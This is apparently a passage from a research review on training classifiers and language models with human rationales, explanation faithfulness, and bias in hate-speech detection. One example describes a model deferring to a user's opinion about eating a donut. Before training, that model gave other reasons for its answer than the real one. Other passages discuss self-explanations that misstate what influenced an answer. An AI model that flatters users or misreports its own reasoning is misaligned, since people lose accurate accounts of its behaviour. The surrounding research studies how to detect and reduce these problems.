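The supervised attention points to "hate", but four fifths of the information comes from "movie". Attention rollout does this kind of calculation through all the layers, so its result can differ from the top layer's attention. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement with the highlights in each layer and found that supervising top-layer attention had changed agreement only in the top layer.

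The supervised models also did slightly better on reviews from other sources. On full-length film reviews, for example, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer runs went badly. The other attribution methods give little support for the idea that the models generalised better because they relied more on the words people marked, although this gain and the improved attention scores would probably suggest it on their own.

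### Forcing the whole network to agree

Guiding rollout or input × gradient with an ordinary explanation loss barely changed even the scores of the method being guided. The models could match the highlights, since training on the explanation loss alone raised the AUC of rollout to 89.4. But when training also had to keep classification accurate, the explanation loss for rollout was 0.064, twice the 0.032 reached by training on that loss alone. Raising λ lowered the explanation loss but raised the classification loss.

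Constrained training keeps the explanation loss close to its lowest achievable value, which prevents this. The table shows the results.

| Constrained attribution | AUC of that attribution | AUC of DecompX with classification head | F1 on SST | F1 on full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | – | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Attention rollout | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
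| Input × gradient | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

Even a near-perfect match with the highlights in the top layer did not change DecompX's agreement with them, and it did not reduce accuracy on SST. Constraining rollout instead improved every other method's agreement with the highlights too, including ALTI's, which rose from 59.0 to 87.9. This is good evidence that the model had come to rely more on the marked words, but F1 fell by more than three points on SST and also fell on all four sets of reviews from other sources.

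That result fits poorly with the idea that a model which is right for the right reasons will generalise better. In this experiment, the models that relied most on human-marked words did worse on unfamiliar reviews. One possible reason is that the unmarked words contain useful evidence, as Zaidan and colleagues had found with a much simpler classifier. Ferreira and colleagues also found no correlation, across training runs, between how plausible a model's word scores were and how well it classified unfamiliar reviews. They tested only one pre-trained model on one task, though they doubt that other tasks would give different results.

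### Plausible attention from ordinary data

Word scores may become more plausible without human highlights. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (2025), Metzner, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers to identify from pathology reports which of 69 sites in the body a cancer had started in. Specialists had highlighted the passages that supported the diagnosis. These passages averaged about 14 words in reports of nearly 600.

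The researchers added each highlighted passage to the training data as a separate short text labelled with the diagnosis, instead of using an explanation loss. In preliminary trials, using the highlights to supervise attention had worked less well. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of additional full reports. They used Clinical Longformer, a transformer pre-trained on medical text, both in its standard form and with an added attention mechanism for words and phrases.

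| Training data | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, added attention | F1, standard | F1, added attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 90.0% | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Reports and 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 90.4% | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The rationales did not significantly improve accuracy for either model, but they did raise F1 for the model with added attention. F1 here gives rare cancers the same weight as common ones. Extra reports gave better results on every measure. When the researchers added rationales for only ten common cancers, up to 1,000 for each, overall performance generally fell.

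Metzner and colleagues measured plausibility by checking how far the words with the highest attention scores in 2,446 test reports overlapped with the specialists' highlights. The overlap was greatest for the model trained on reports and rationales, but the model trained on extra reports scored about as well on individual words and fell behind only on phrases. A model trained only on the rationales had the least overlap.

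Metzner and colleagues also trained a model on reports from which they had deleted the highlighted passages. When tested on complete reports, it matched the 90.0% accuracy of a model trained on complete reports and gave the highlighted words about as much attention. A model can therefore learn to make these diagnoses without the passages the specialists considered decisive. High attention on such a passage does not show that the diagnosis depends on it, and they did not test whether the attention scores were faithful.

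### Could the attribution methods be missing a real change?

A defender of explanation losses could object to using one attribution method to check another because, as Kamp and colleagues point out, these methods tend to disagree even about the same text. In the experiment on top-layer attention, ALTI showed a modest change and DecompX showed none, and there is no independent record of what the model did to establish which was right. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' punctuation experiment, SHAP scores hardly changed although the models' behaviour had, so stable scores are weak evidence that a model has stayed the same.

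The objection has limits. When Ferreira and colleagues constrained rollout, all the methods moved together, so the methods can detect a large shift towards the marked words. They may have missed a small shift, but that would still be much less than the jump from 35.6 to 78.6 in the supervised attention suggests.

Researchers can get around the problem by planting a false clue, as Ross and colleagues did with grey squares, and then testing directly whether the model uses it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) did this with images of clothing on photographic backgrounds. In the training images, the type of clothing was correlated with a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The human rationale was the outline of the clothing.

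One group of training methods used the outline to penalise explanations with high scores outside it or reward explanations whose scores matched it. The other group used it to change the training images. The most successful method in this second group also trained the model on copies that showed only the clothing. To see what each model relied on, the researchers tested it on images containing only the clothing and on images containing only the false clue.

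Working on the explanation increased the share of scores inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the false clue no longer predicted the label. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved plausibility less. This training worked best for squares and backgrounds, which cropping to the outline removes, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

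The gains in plausibility also varied between attribution methods. Training guided the model's gradient attributions, and two related methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, improved along with them. LIME, SHAP and a method that covers up parts of the image had smaller and less consistent gains. So checking with a second attribution method can still give too favourable a result if that method resembles the one guided in training.

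Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Agreement with a human rationale may be a reasonable sign that a model uses the right evidence as long as nobody trains for it directly.

Explanations did not always become more faithful when they became more plausible or when the model behaved better. The researchers tested faithfulness by altering parts of each image and checking whether the parts the explanation scored highest affected the output most. In one case, where the corner square matched the clothing in 95% of training images, they combined all their training methods. The model then relied more on the clothing and was more accurate on images with random squares. Its explanations pointed to the clothing, but they were less faithful than before. The researchers think the explanations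 had shifted towards the clothing more than the model's actual reliance had. The original model's explanations had been faithful because they pointed to the square it was using.

A faithful explanation can thus reveal bad reasoning, and a model can improve while its explanations become less accurate. Both facts also matter for text, although text rarely has an outline that separates the relevant evidence so clearly.

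### Why people cannot write the faithful answer

Training on human-written explanations can reward a model for misdescribing how it reached its label. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example both label "I hate this movie" as negative, A because of "hate" and B because of "movie". If an annotator writes, "The writer says outright that they hate the film", that explanation fits A's reason but not B's, yet training on it would reward both equally for reproducing it.

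An annotator who knew that B relied on "movie" could write that in an explanation, but the same explanation would be wrong for A. Finding out which reasons a particular model used requires experiments on that model.

Several groups therefore run the experiment first and build the training target from the result. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes the aim as consistency between a model's statements about itself and its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model's statement that it refuses requests involving discrimination is faithful only if the model does refuse them.

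### Targets built from the most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, first found the most influential word in each text. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how far the probability of the model's chosen label fell, in effect measuring comprehensiveness one word at a time. If hiding "hate" in "I hate waking up early" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.3, its influence is 0.6.

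They made three kinds of explanation from the most influential word. The model had to name the word, rewrite the text with the word blanked out, or replace the word so that the label would change, as in "I love waking up early". They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-following model, on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training so that it would not lose other skills.

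An explanation counted as faithful if editing the text based on the explanation changed the model's label. The table shows the share of faithful explanations from the larger model before and after training.

| Explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Relation between two sentences | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Blank out the word | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
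| Replace the word | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both model sizes, faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on the correct labels for the same tasks mostly had little effect on faithfulness or lowered it, so the gain came from the explanations.

The scores look low partly because the test is strict. In many texts, hiding any one word doesn't change the label. On a sample of tweets, even the targets Doi and colleagues built for the smaller model passed only 34.2% of the time. With two possible labels, hiding the most influential word will change the label if hiding any single word can, so 34.2% is close to the most a one-word explanation could achieve on those tweets. After training to name the most influential word, the smaller model scored 30.0% on new tweets, up from 12.0%.

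The gains carried over best for models trained to name words. When these models could list any number of words, the share of faithful explanations on tweets still rose, from 0.234 to 0.435 for the larger model. Training on tweets also improved the larger model's explanations on the two other tasks, by 0.072 for sentence pairs and 0.044 for news. It named emotional words and negations in tweets but words such as "Iraq" and "Google" in news items, so it had not just memorised a list. Models trained to blank out or replace words did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

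Training on one kind of explanation also sometimes improved another. On tweets, learning to name the word that supported a label made the larger model better at rewriting the text to change the label, even though the two outputs look quite different.

Doi and colleagues consider the models' accuracy sufficiently preserved, but it fell sharply in some cases. After the larger model was trained to name influential words, its explanations described it better, but its accuracy at classifying news items dropped from 81.5% to 59.7%.

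### Rewarding a model for admitting an influence

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to explain their own answers faithfully. They added text to a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it answers "to be helpful". When the researchers insert the word "secretly", it answers "to take credit". A faithful explanation should then mention "secretly", because adding the word changed the answer. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

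The reward for each explanation was

r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers evaluated the result by measuring, across a dataset, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. Suppose an insertion changes the answer to 50 questions out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ 2,500 = 0.6. The researchers balanced their data this way so that a model could not score well by always or never mentioning the insertion.

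They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with eight billion parameters, on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations. Some insertions were single words such as "secretly". Others suggested an answer, for example by stating that a teacher believed it was A. For single words, the correlation after training was 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For suggested answers, the best correlation was 0.664, up from near zero. It reached 0.691 on question sets the models had not trained on.

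Transfer between the two types of insertion was much weaker. Llama trained on single words scored 0.178 on suggested answers. Llama trained on suggested answers did not show this effect on single words, and neither did Qwen. A model that had learned to disclose whatever influenced it should have done better.

Cheah and colleagues also used ordinary supervised training to teach models to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For single words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when the same models had to explain their answers in sentences, they often failed to report the influence and wrote something generic, such as that the word did not affect the decision.

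Reinforcement learning made explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to name something irrelevant, but they may also leave out context that a reader needs. The automatic check counted only forms of the inserted word, so it could miss a paraphrase.

A more basic problem is that the researchers' records of which insertions were influential may be partly out of date, because they made them before training changed the model. Part of the measured gain could come from the model's answers drifting towards the old records instead of from more honest explanations. Cheah and colleagues did not measure this drift.

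### Outdated and borrowed labels

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined this problem directly in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3 to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They took the correct answers from the model as it was before training. To keep the model's behaviour stable, they penalised it for departing from its original answers to ordinary questions.

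Training still changed some of the model's behaviour, so its explanations could be compared with both its original and its current behaviour. Where the two differed and the explanation matched one of them, it usually matched the current behaviour: 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

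The explanations were also mostly accurate for behaviour that the model learned separately. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions but gave it no explanations for them. It still correctly predicted how 90.5% of those answers would change if there were no hint. This suggests that fixed labels can teach a model a procedure for describing its behaviour that can still work after the behaviour changes.

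Training on another model's labels also worked, but less well. When Qwen trained only on Llama's labels, which agreed with Qwen's own in 53% of cases, its explanations matched its current behaviour 69% of the time, compared with 88% when it trained on its own labels. The explanations still matched Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's.

This result qualifies the argument that a target for faithfulness must come from the model itself, because a similar model can supply useful, if noisy, training data. It does not support using human-written reasons as a target. Llama's labels recorded how another language model's answers changed under the same edits, and an annotator's sentence about why an answer is right does not contain that information. The task was also narrow, with one known hint at a time and a fixed form of answer.

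### How far training carries beyond planted hints

Most of these experiments use influences that researchers inserted, which makes it easy to establish what affected the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) compared planted hints with more ordinary variations of a question. The researchers gave the reasoning a model wrote before answering to a second language model, the simulator. They rewarded reasoning that helped the simulator predict the model's answer to another version of the question. When the reasoning didn't help, the model rewrote it, and the researchers kept rewrites that led to a correct prediction.

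In one case, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut and adds, "I think the answer is no". The model answers "no", but without that remark it answers "yes". Before training, its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified the answer on other grounds. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but its reasoning made this clear. It argued that eating the donut was wrong, then stated that it would adjust its response to align with the user's view.

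On SNLI, the parent dataset of e-SNLI, the simulator could detect 87% of influential hints from the reasoning, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. On ordinary variations, such as asking about "least" instead of "most", the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from the model answering more consistently, not from better reasoning text. Training on hints did not help with ordinary variations, or vice versa.

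Most of the benefit also disappeared when the type of hint changed. On a 0 to 100 scale that combines detection with avoiding false alarms, training raised the score from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on a model's answers that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched the model's responses to real user prompts for odd behaviour, edited the prompts, and measured the effect. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

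The researchers trained two Qwen models on thousands of such results, asking them whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which were absent from training. This transfer is broader than earlier work had found, but the models only had to judge edits that someone else proposed, whereas a user who asks for an explanation usually wants the model to identify the cause.

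Training for that harder task raised the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to planted hints from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. On the naturally occurring cases, Karvonen and colleagues gave the trained models' open-ended explanations to other language models and had them predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they often contained specific, confident claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of those claims were wrong.

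Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen and Llama on the same experimental records about themselves and about each other, and each model learned to predict the other as well as that model learned to predict itself. Guo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a model has some special access to itself, since the explanations followed changes that were absent from the training labels, but the two tests measure different things.

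## Does training on human rationales reduce bias against the groups a text mentions?

Abusive text often names a group, so a classifier trained only on labels can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. It may then flag "My Muslim neighbours invited us to dinner". This harms the people moderation should protect, since they often name their own group when they write about their lives. Mathew and colleagues give the example of an affectionate message with a reclaimed slur, which a classifier may mark as hateful because it associates the word with Black people. A classifier can also miss abuse aimed at a group.

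### Three ways to measure the bias

Overall accuracy can hide both errors, because posts about any one group make up a small part of the test data. Mathew and colleagues therefore used three measures that Borkan and others published in 2019. Each is an AUC, which here means how often the classifier scores the abusive post higher when an abusive post is paired with a harmless one. Random scores would again give 0.5. The measures differ in which posts they compare.

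Suppose a classifier gives eight posts these probabilities of being abusive:

| | Abusive posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Do not mention the group | 0.65 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.1 |

- **Subgroup AUC** compares abusive and harmless posts that both mention the group. Of the four pairs in the top row, the classifier gets only one wrong, 0.6 against 0.7, so the result is 3/4.
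- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless posts that mention the group with abusive posts that don't. The harmless post at 0.7 outranks both abusive posts, so the result is 2/4. A low value points to false alarms about the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares abusive posts that mention the group with harmless posts that don't. All four pairs are in the right order, so the result is 1. A low value points to missed abuse.

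A low BPSN AUC with a high BNSP AUC, as here, is typical of a classifier that raises its score whenever a post contains the group's name. Subgroup AUC measures how well the classifier separates abusive from harmless posts that mention the group. It can't detect this problem, because adding 0.1 to the score of every such post would not change how they rank against each other. None of the three metrics measures how many harmless posts a moderation system would remove, which also depends on the score threshold for removal.

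To get one figure for all groups, researchers take a power mean:

M = ( (1/N) Σ_s m_s^p )^(1/p), with p = −5

where m_s is the AUC for group s and N is the number of groups. The negative power gives more weight to low values. If one group has an AUC of 0.9 and another 0.6, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the power mean is 0.67. A model can't easily make up for failing one group by doing well on the others.

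### What HateXplain found

The HateXplain dataset contains 9,055 posts from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, another social network. Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words common in abuse, so even the harmless posts tend to contain such words. They tried out 621 annotators and kept 253. Three annotators classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted, and the dataset uses the majority's choices. After the researchers set aside 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels, 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts remained.

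Two or three people then highlighted words in each hateful or offensive post. They marked between five and six words on average, and the average post had 23. The average overlap between two people's highlights was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen words. To measure bias, the researchers counted both hateful and offensive posts as abusive and used the ten groups that appeared in at least 100 posts: Africans, Arabs, Asians, Caucasians, Hispanics, gay people, Jews, Muslims, refugees and women.

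Annotators often marked the names of groups as well as the insults. The three most common content words in the highlights of hateful posts were two slurs and "moslems", and in offensive posts "white" was among the top three. So supervising attention with these highlights doesn't simply teach a model to ignore group names. But in normal posts, the attention target gives every word equal weight, which discourages the model from concentrating on a name. Either the highlights or the equal weights could affect bias, and the experiment did not separate their effects. Mathew and colleagues credit the presence of group names in the highlights.

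With attention supervision, BERT's subgroup AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.807, its BPSN AUC from 0.709 to 0.745 and its BNSP AUC from 0.757 to 0.763. For a recurrent network that reads text word by word in both directions, supervision raised subgroup AUC from 0.653 to 0.691 but lowered BPSN AUC, the measure closest to the harm of flagging innocent posts, from 0.662 to 0.636. The recurrent network's results therefore don't fully support Mathew and colleagues' conclusion that training on rationales reduces bias on every measure.

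The combined figures also don't show the large differences between groups. Even the best model had a subgroup AUC of only about 0.7 for posts about Asians. The experiment had no control with random highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues later found that random highlights could produce many of the same gains in accuracy.

The model's design also affects these bias scores. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) replaced the recurrent network's attention layer with a second recurrent layer, so that each word's weight also depends on the words before and after it. Subgroup AUC rose from 0.691 to 0.734 and BPSN AUC from 0.636 to 0.724. Both versions learned from the same highlights, so the highlights can't explain the difference. The gain in BPSN AUC is about twice as large as any change Mathew and colleagues obtained by adding highlights.

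### Two other ways to use the same highlights

Kim, Lee and Sohn introduced masked rationale prediction in 2022. As Eilertsen and colleagues describe it, the method adds a training stage before BERT learns to classify posts. The model receives each word's usual vector plus a second vector that records whether annotators marked the word. Some of these second vectors are replaced with zeros, and the model has to predict the missing marks. For "I hate this movie", the input might show that "I" and "this" are unmarked, and the model would have to predict that "hate" is marked and "movie" is not. The loss covers only the words whose marks are hidden.

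BERT then trains on the labels in the usual way, starting from the parameters it learned in the first stage. This second stage has no explanation loss, so training can change how BERT distributes attention, and the highlights influence the final classifier only through those starting parameters.

Supervised rational attention, the method of Eilertsen and colleagues, keeps the explanation loss throughout training. The method marks a word if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights included it. The loss penalises the squared difference between these marks and the attention weights of a single head in a middle layer of BERT. The researchers found little difference when they tried other heads or nearby layers. The loss applies only to hateful and offensive posts, whereas Mathew and colleagues also supervise attention on normal ones.

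The table compares the three methods with plain BERT on HateXplain, with IoU F1 as the measure of plausibility.

| Model | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.130 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.120 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.704 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 | 0.141 |
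| Supervised rational attention | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 | 0.539 |

The model with by far the most human-like explanations has the lowest subgroup AUC. BERT-HateXplain improves on plain BERT in all three bias measures, although its attention agrees slightly less with the human highlights. Explanation quality and fairness therefore don't rise together in this table, as they should if both came from the same change inside the model.

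Eilertsen and colleagues interpret their result as a trade-off. Their model is worse at separating abuse from harmless posts about the same group, but it has the second-best BNSP AUC in the table, which they take as a sign that it misses less abuse.

### Did the highlights cause the low score?

The table's figures for plain BERT and BERT-HateXplain come from Mathew and colleagues, while Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own model with their own settings and a new split of the data into training and test posts. Supervising attention may therefore not be the reason their model appears less fair than plain BERT. Testing this requires a version of their model trained without highlights. They trained one while testing different values of α, the weight of the explanation loss (called λ in most other papers).

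| α | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no supervision) | 0.7165 | 0.7170 | 0.8169 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.7120 | 0.7211 | 0.8186 | 0.537 |
| 100 | 0.7157 | 0.7192 | 0.8204 | 0.572 |

Even without highlights, the researchers' BERT had a subgroup AUC of 0.7165, far below the published 0.762. The low score must therefore come from something other than the highlights, such as the choice of test posts or the way they calculated the measure. The good BNSP score must also have another cause, since the model without highlights scored 0.8169, well above the published 0.757.

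Across the three settings in the table, agreement with the highlights rose from almost nothing to 0.572, while no bias measure moved by more than 0.005. Other settings gave slightly larger changes, such as a BNSP AUC of 0.8244 with α at 0.5, but chance differences between runs are at least as large. With α at 10, BNSP AUC was 0.835 in the main experiment and 0.8186 in the series above. Supervision therefore probably had no measurable effect on bias.

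Another possible cause is the decision to supervise only abusive posts. A model that learns to attend to marked words in abuse, including group names, might also attend to those names in all other posts. Eilertsen and colleagues report a case consistent with this, in which their model put over 99% of its attention on a reclaimed slur in a friendly post, although it still classified the post as harmless. This can't explain the gap to plain BERT either, because the gap was there without supervision, but it might explain why their method didn't produce the improvement that Mathew and colleagues saw. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the equal-weight target for normal posts.

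The labels could also distort the measures. Two researchers reviewed posts that the supervised model had got wrong and judged the original label doubtful in 335 of them. Without these posts, the model's F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796, and its fairness scores also improved. But dropping only test posts that a model gets wrong will nearly always improve its results, so these gains provide little evidence about the effect of the highlights.

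Ferreira and colleagues' findings on supervised attention make the absence of an effect less surprising. Here the loss acts on only one of the 144 attention heads, so the others can still carry information about a group's name to the classifier.

### Moral reasons, and languages other than English

Annotators can also explain what is morally wrong with a comment, which might give a model better evidence than a list of offensive words. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, using 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments from politicians' Instagram accounts, half of them offensive. Two experts assigned each comment up to three of the five moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and marked the words that led them to each choice. For example, in a comment that called someone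 "disgusting" for celebrating the murder of Jews, they marked that word as a purity concern.

The training method closely follows supervised rational attention, but it trains the attention in BERT's last layer to match the moral highlights. The next table shows the hate speech detection results for BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, and for multilingual BERT.

| Model | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | IoU F1 |
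|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau, labels only | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.761 |
| BERTimbau, moral highlights | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.969 | 0.920 | 0.836 |
| Multilingual BERT, labels only | 0.534 | 0.465 | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.819 |
| Multilingual BERT, moral highlights | 0.541 | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.534 | 0.837 |

For BERTimbau, the explanations became more human-like and all three bias measures fell slightly. Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable, which is reasonable given how small the changes were. The test set has about 700 comments, so each group can appear in only a few of them. Vargas and colleagues also identify groups using word lists that include politicians' names and political labels such as "fascist", so their scores reflect more than bias against the kinds of groups in HateXplain.

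Multilingual BERT did barely better than guessing, yet its attention overlapped more with the human highlights than that of the ordinary BERTimbau model, which was right 90% of the time. A model's highlights can evidently be plausible, meaning they agree with people's choices, even when the model can't do the task, let alone do it fairly.

Researchers have only recently begun to collect highlights for hate speech in Hindi and Telugu. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) provides them for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. One example shows why local annotators matter. In a Hindi post, the writer invites anyone who feels offended to comment, since "dogs are allowed to bark". Annotators marked the words for feeling offended, dogs and barking, all insulting in context, but three large language models marked only the word for dogs.

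In the first stage of training, which lasts three passes through the data, human highlights are the target for the classifier's attention. In the second stage, the target comes from the classifier's own outputs. The training program runs the classifier on single words, pairs and triples from each post, compares the results with those for the whole post, and uses the differences to score each word. The top words, usually five, become the new target. The explanation a user sees also includes any words that Llama 3.1, a separate language model, labels as hateful. Those extra words can bring the explanation closer to the human highlights, but they aren't based on what the classifier did.

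Adding human highlights improved the accuracy of MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, from 86.0% to 87.4% in Telugu, from 82.7% to 83.6% in Hindi and from 83.1% to 84.3% in English. The full method reached 88.8% in Telugu, 87.5% in Hindi and 86.0% in English, though it used a different underlying model for Hindi. Rehman and colleagues don't report any bias measures. A more accurate classifier could still flag more harmless posts about a particular minority, so their results don't show whether training on highlights reduces bias in these languages.

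### When "a" and "on" count as aggression

Classifiers can also treat a group unfairly without reacting to its name. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, studied a system that detects aggression and grief in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. It was meant to help community workers step in before grief led to retaliation. A false alarm could lead to young Black and Latino people being treated as criminals for an innocent remark.

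The researchers tested the existing neural network by hiding one word at a time and measuring how the network's confidence changed. Among 419 tweets that it classified as aggressive, the most influential word was "on" in 24 cases and "a" in 15. The researchers then inserted each word into tweets where it sounded natural. Adding "on" changed the network's classification from non-aggressive to aggressive for about 5% of the tweets, and adding "a" did so for about 3%.

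Social work experts found reasons in the text itself for 274 of the 329 tweets labelled aggressive, and in each of these they marked the smallest set of words that made it aggressive. Zhong and colleagues used these highlights to train a recurrent network with attention, and compared it with the same network trained on labels alone. The table also includes the existing system. The last two rows give the average number of tweets, out of 800, whose classification changed to aggressive after the insertion.

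| | Existing system | New network, labels only | New network, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 69.4 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| An expert-marked word has the most influence | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Changed by adding "a" | 26.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| Changed by adding "on" | 36.0 | 40.3 | 23.2 |

Training on highlights hardly changed F1, but it reduced the number of altered decisions for all six words that the researchers inserted. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than a shift in attention weights, because it comes from editing the text and observing the output. The network may have been easier to influence than BERT, since it has a single attention layer whose weights directly determine what reaches the classifier.

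"Bias" in this experiment means reliance on words that have nothing to do with aggression. Zhong and colleagues did not compare error rates between groups of people, and all the tweets came from one community and its contacts. Training on highlights did not remove the problem, since the existing system was less sensitive than the new one to two of the six words. The experts also came to doubt 12% of the aggression labels as they learned more about the writers, and an explanation loss cannot correct labeling errors.

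### Penalising reliance on identity words

Researchers can also mark the words a model should not use, rather than the ones it should. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used a similar method, penalising the model's gradients on inputs marked as irrelevant. For hate speech, the marked words can come from a list of identity words such as "black", "female" and "Jewish", so nobody needs to highlight individual posts. As in training on highlights, the loss has two parts, but here the second is the average attribution score of the identity words in the text, multiplied by a weight α.

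The identity penalty conflicts with training on highlights. When annotators mark "Muslims" in an abusive post, an explanation loss rewards attention to the word, while the penalty discourages it. A group's name by itself is a poor reason to call a post abusive, but in "Muslims should not be allowed to vote" it is part of what makes the sentence hateful. A moderate α allows the classifier to use the name when it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

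Earlier results with such penalties were mixed. Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2020 that regularising explanations could reduce reliance on spurious correlations and improve performance. That year, Dimanov and colleagues warned that lowering the importance of sensitive features can make a model less accurate and less fair, and can hide its bias from anyone who inspects the explanations.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested the approach more systematically on two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They looked at race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They left out comments with slurs because a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with penalties based on attention, gradients and occlusion, which removes a word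 and measures the effect.

Their fairness measures differ from those in HateXplain. One kind compares error rates between groups. If a classifier misses 20% of the toxic comments about women and 30% of those about men, the gap is 10 points. The other kind, individual unfairness, measures how much the classifier's score changes when the group mentioned in a comment is swapped for another. If the classifier gives a comment about Black people a toxicity score of 0.80 and the same comment about white people 0.60, the unfairness is 0.20, or 20 points.

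When ordinary BERT was tested on Civil Comments, false-alarm rates differed between groups by only 0.5 points for race and 0.03 for gender. The gaps in missed abuse were much larger, at 10 points for race and 12 for gender. Missed abuse can therefore be a larger source of unfairness than false alarms caused by group names, so a project should measure both kinds of error before choosing a remedy.

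The penalties narrowed the gaps in how often models missed abuse across groups defined by race, gender and religion, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. They also reduced individual unfairness for race. These fairness measures depend only on the models' outputs, so they can't improve just because the explanations look better. Penalties on attention and on a version of input × gradient gave the most dependable results across models and datasets.

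Other remedies had less balanced effects across fairness measures. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the mentioned groups swapped, individual unfairness for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap in missed abuse grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points and the gap in false alarms grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

Wang and colleagues chose α separately for each fairness measure, picking the value that best balanced that measure against accuracy on held-out data. The improvements from the penalties may therefore come from different models, and a single model meant to do well on every measure may improve less. They think this tuning explains why their results are better than those of Dimanov and colleagues, who tuned for accuracy alone. They did not train on human highlights, so their experiment can't establish whether that approach or the penalties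 work better.

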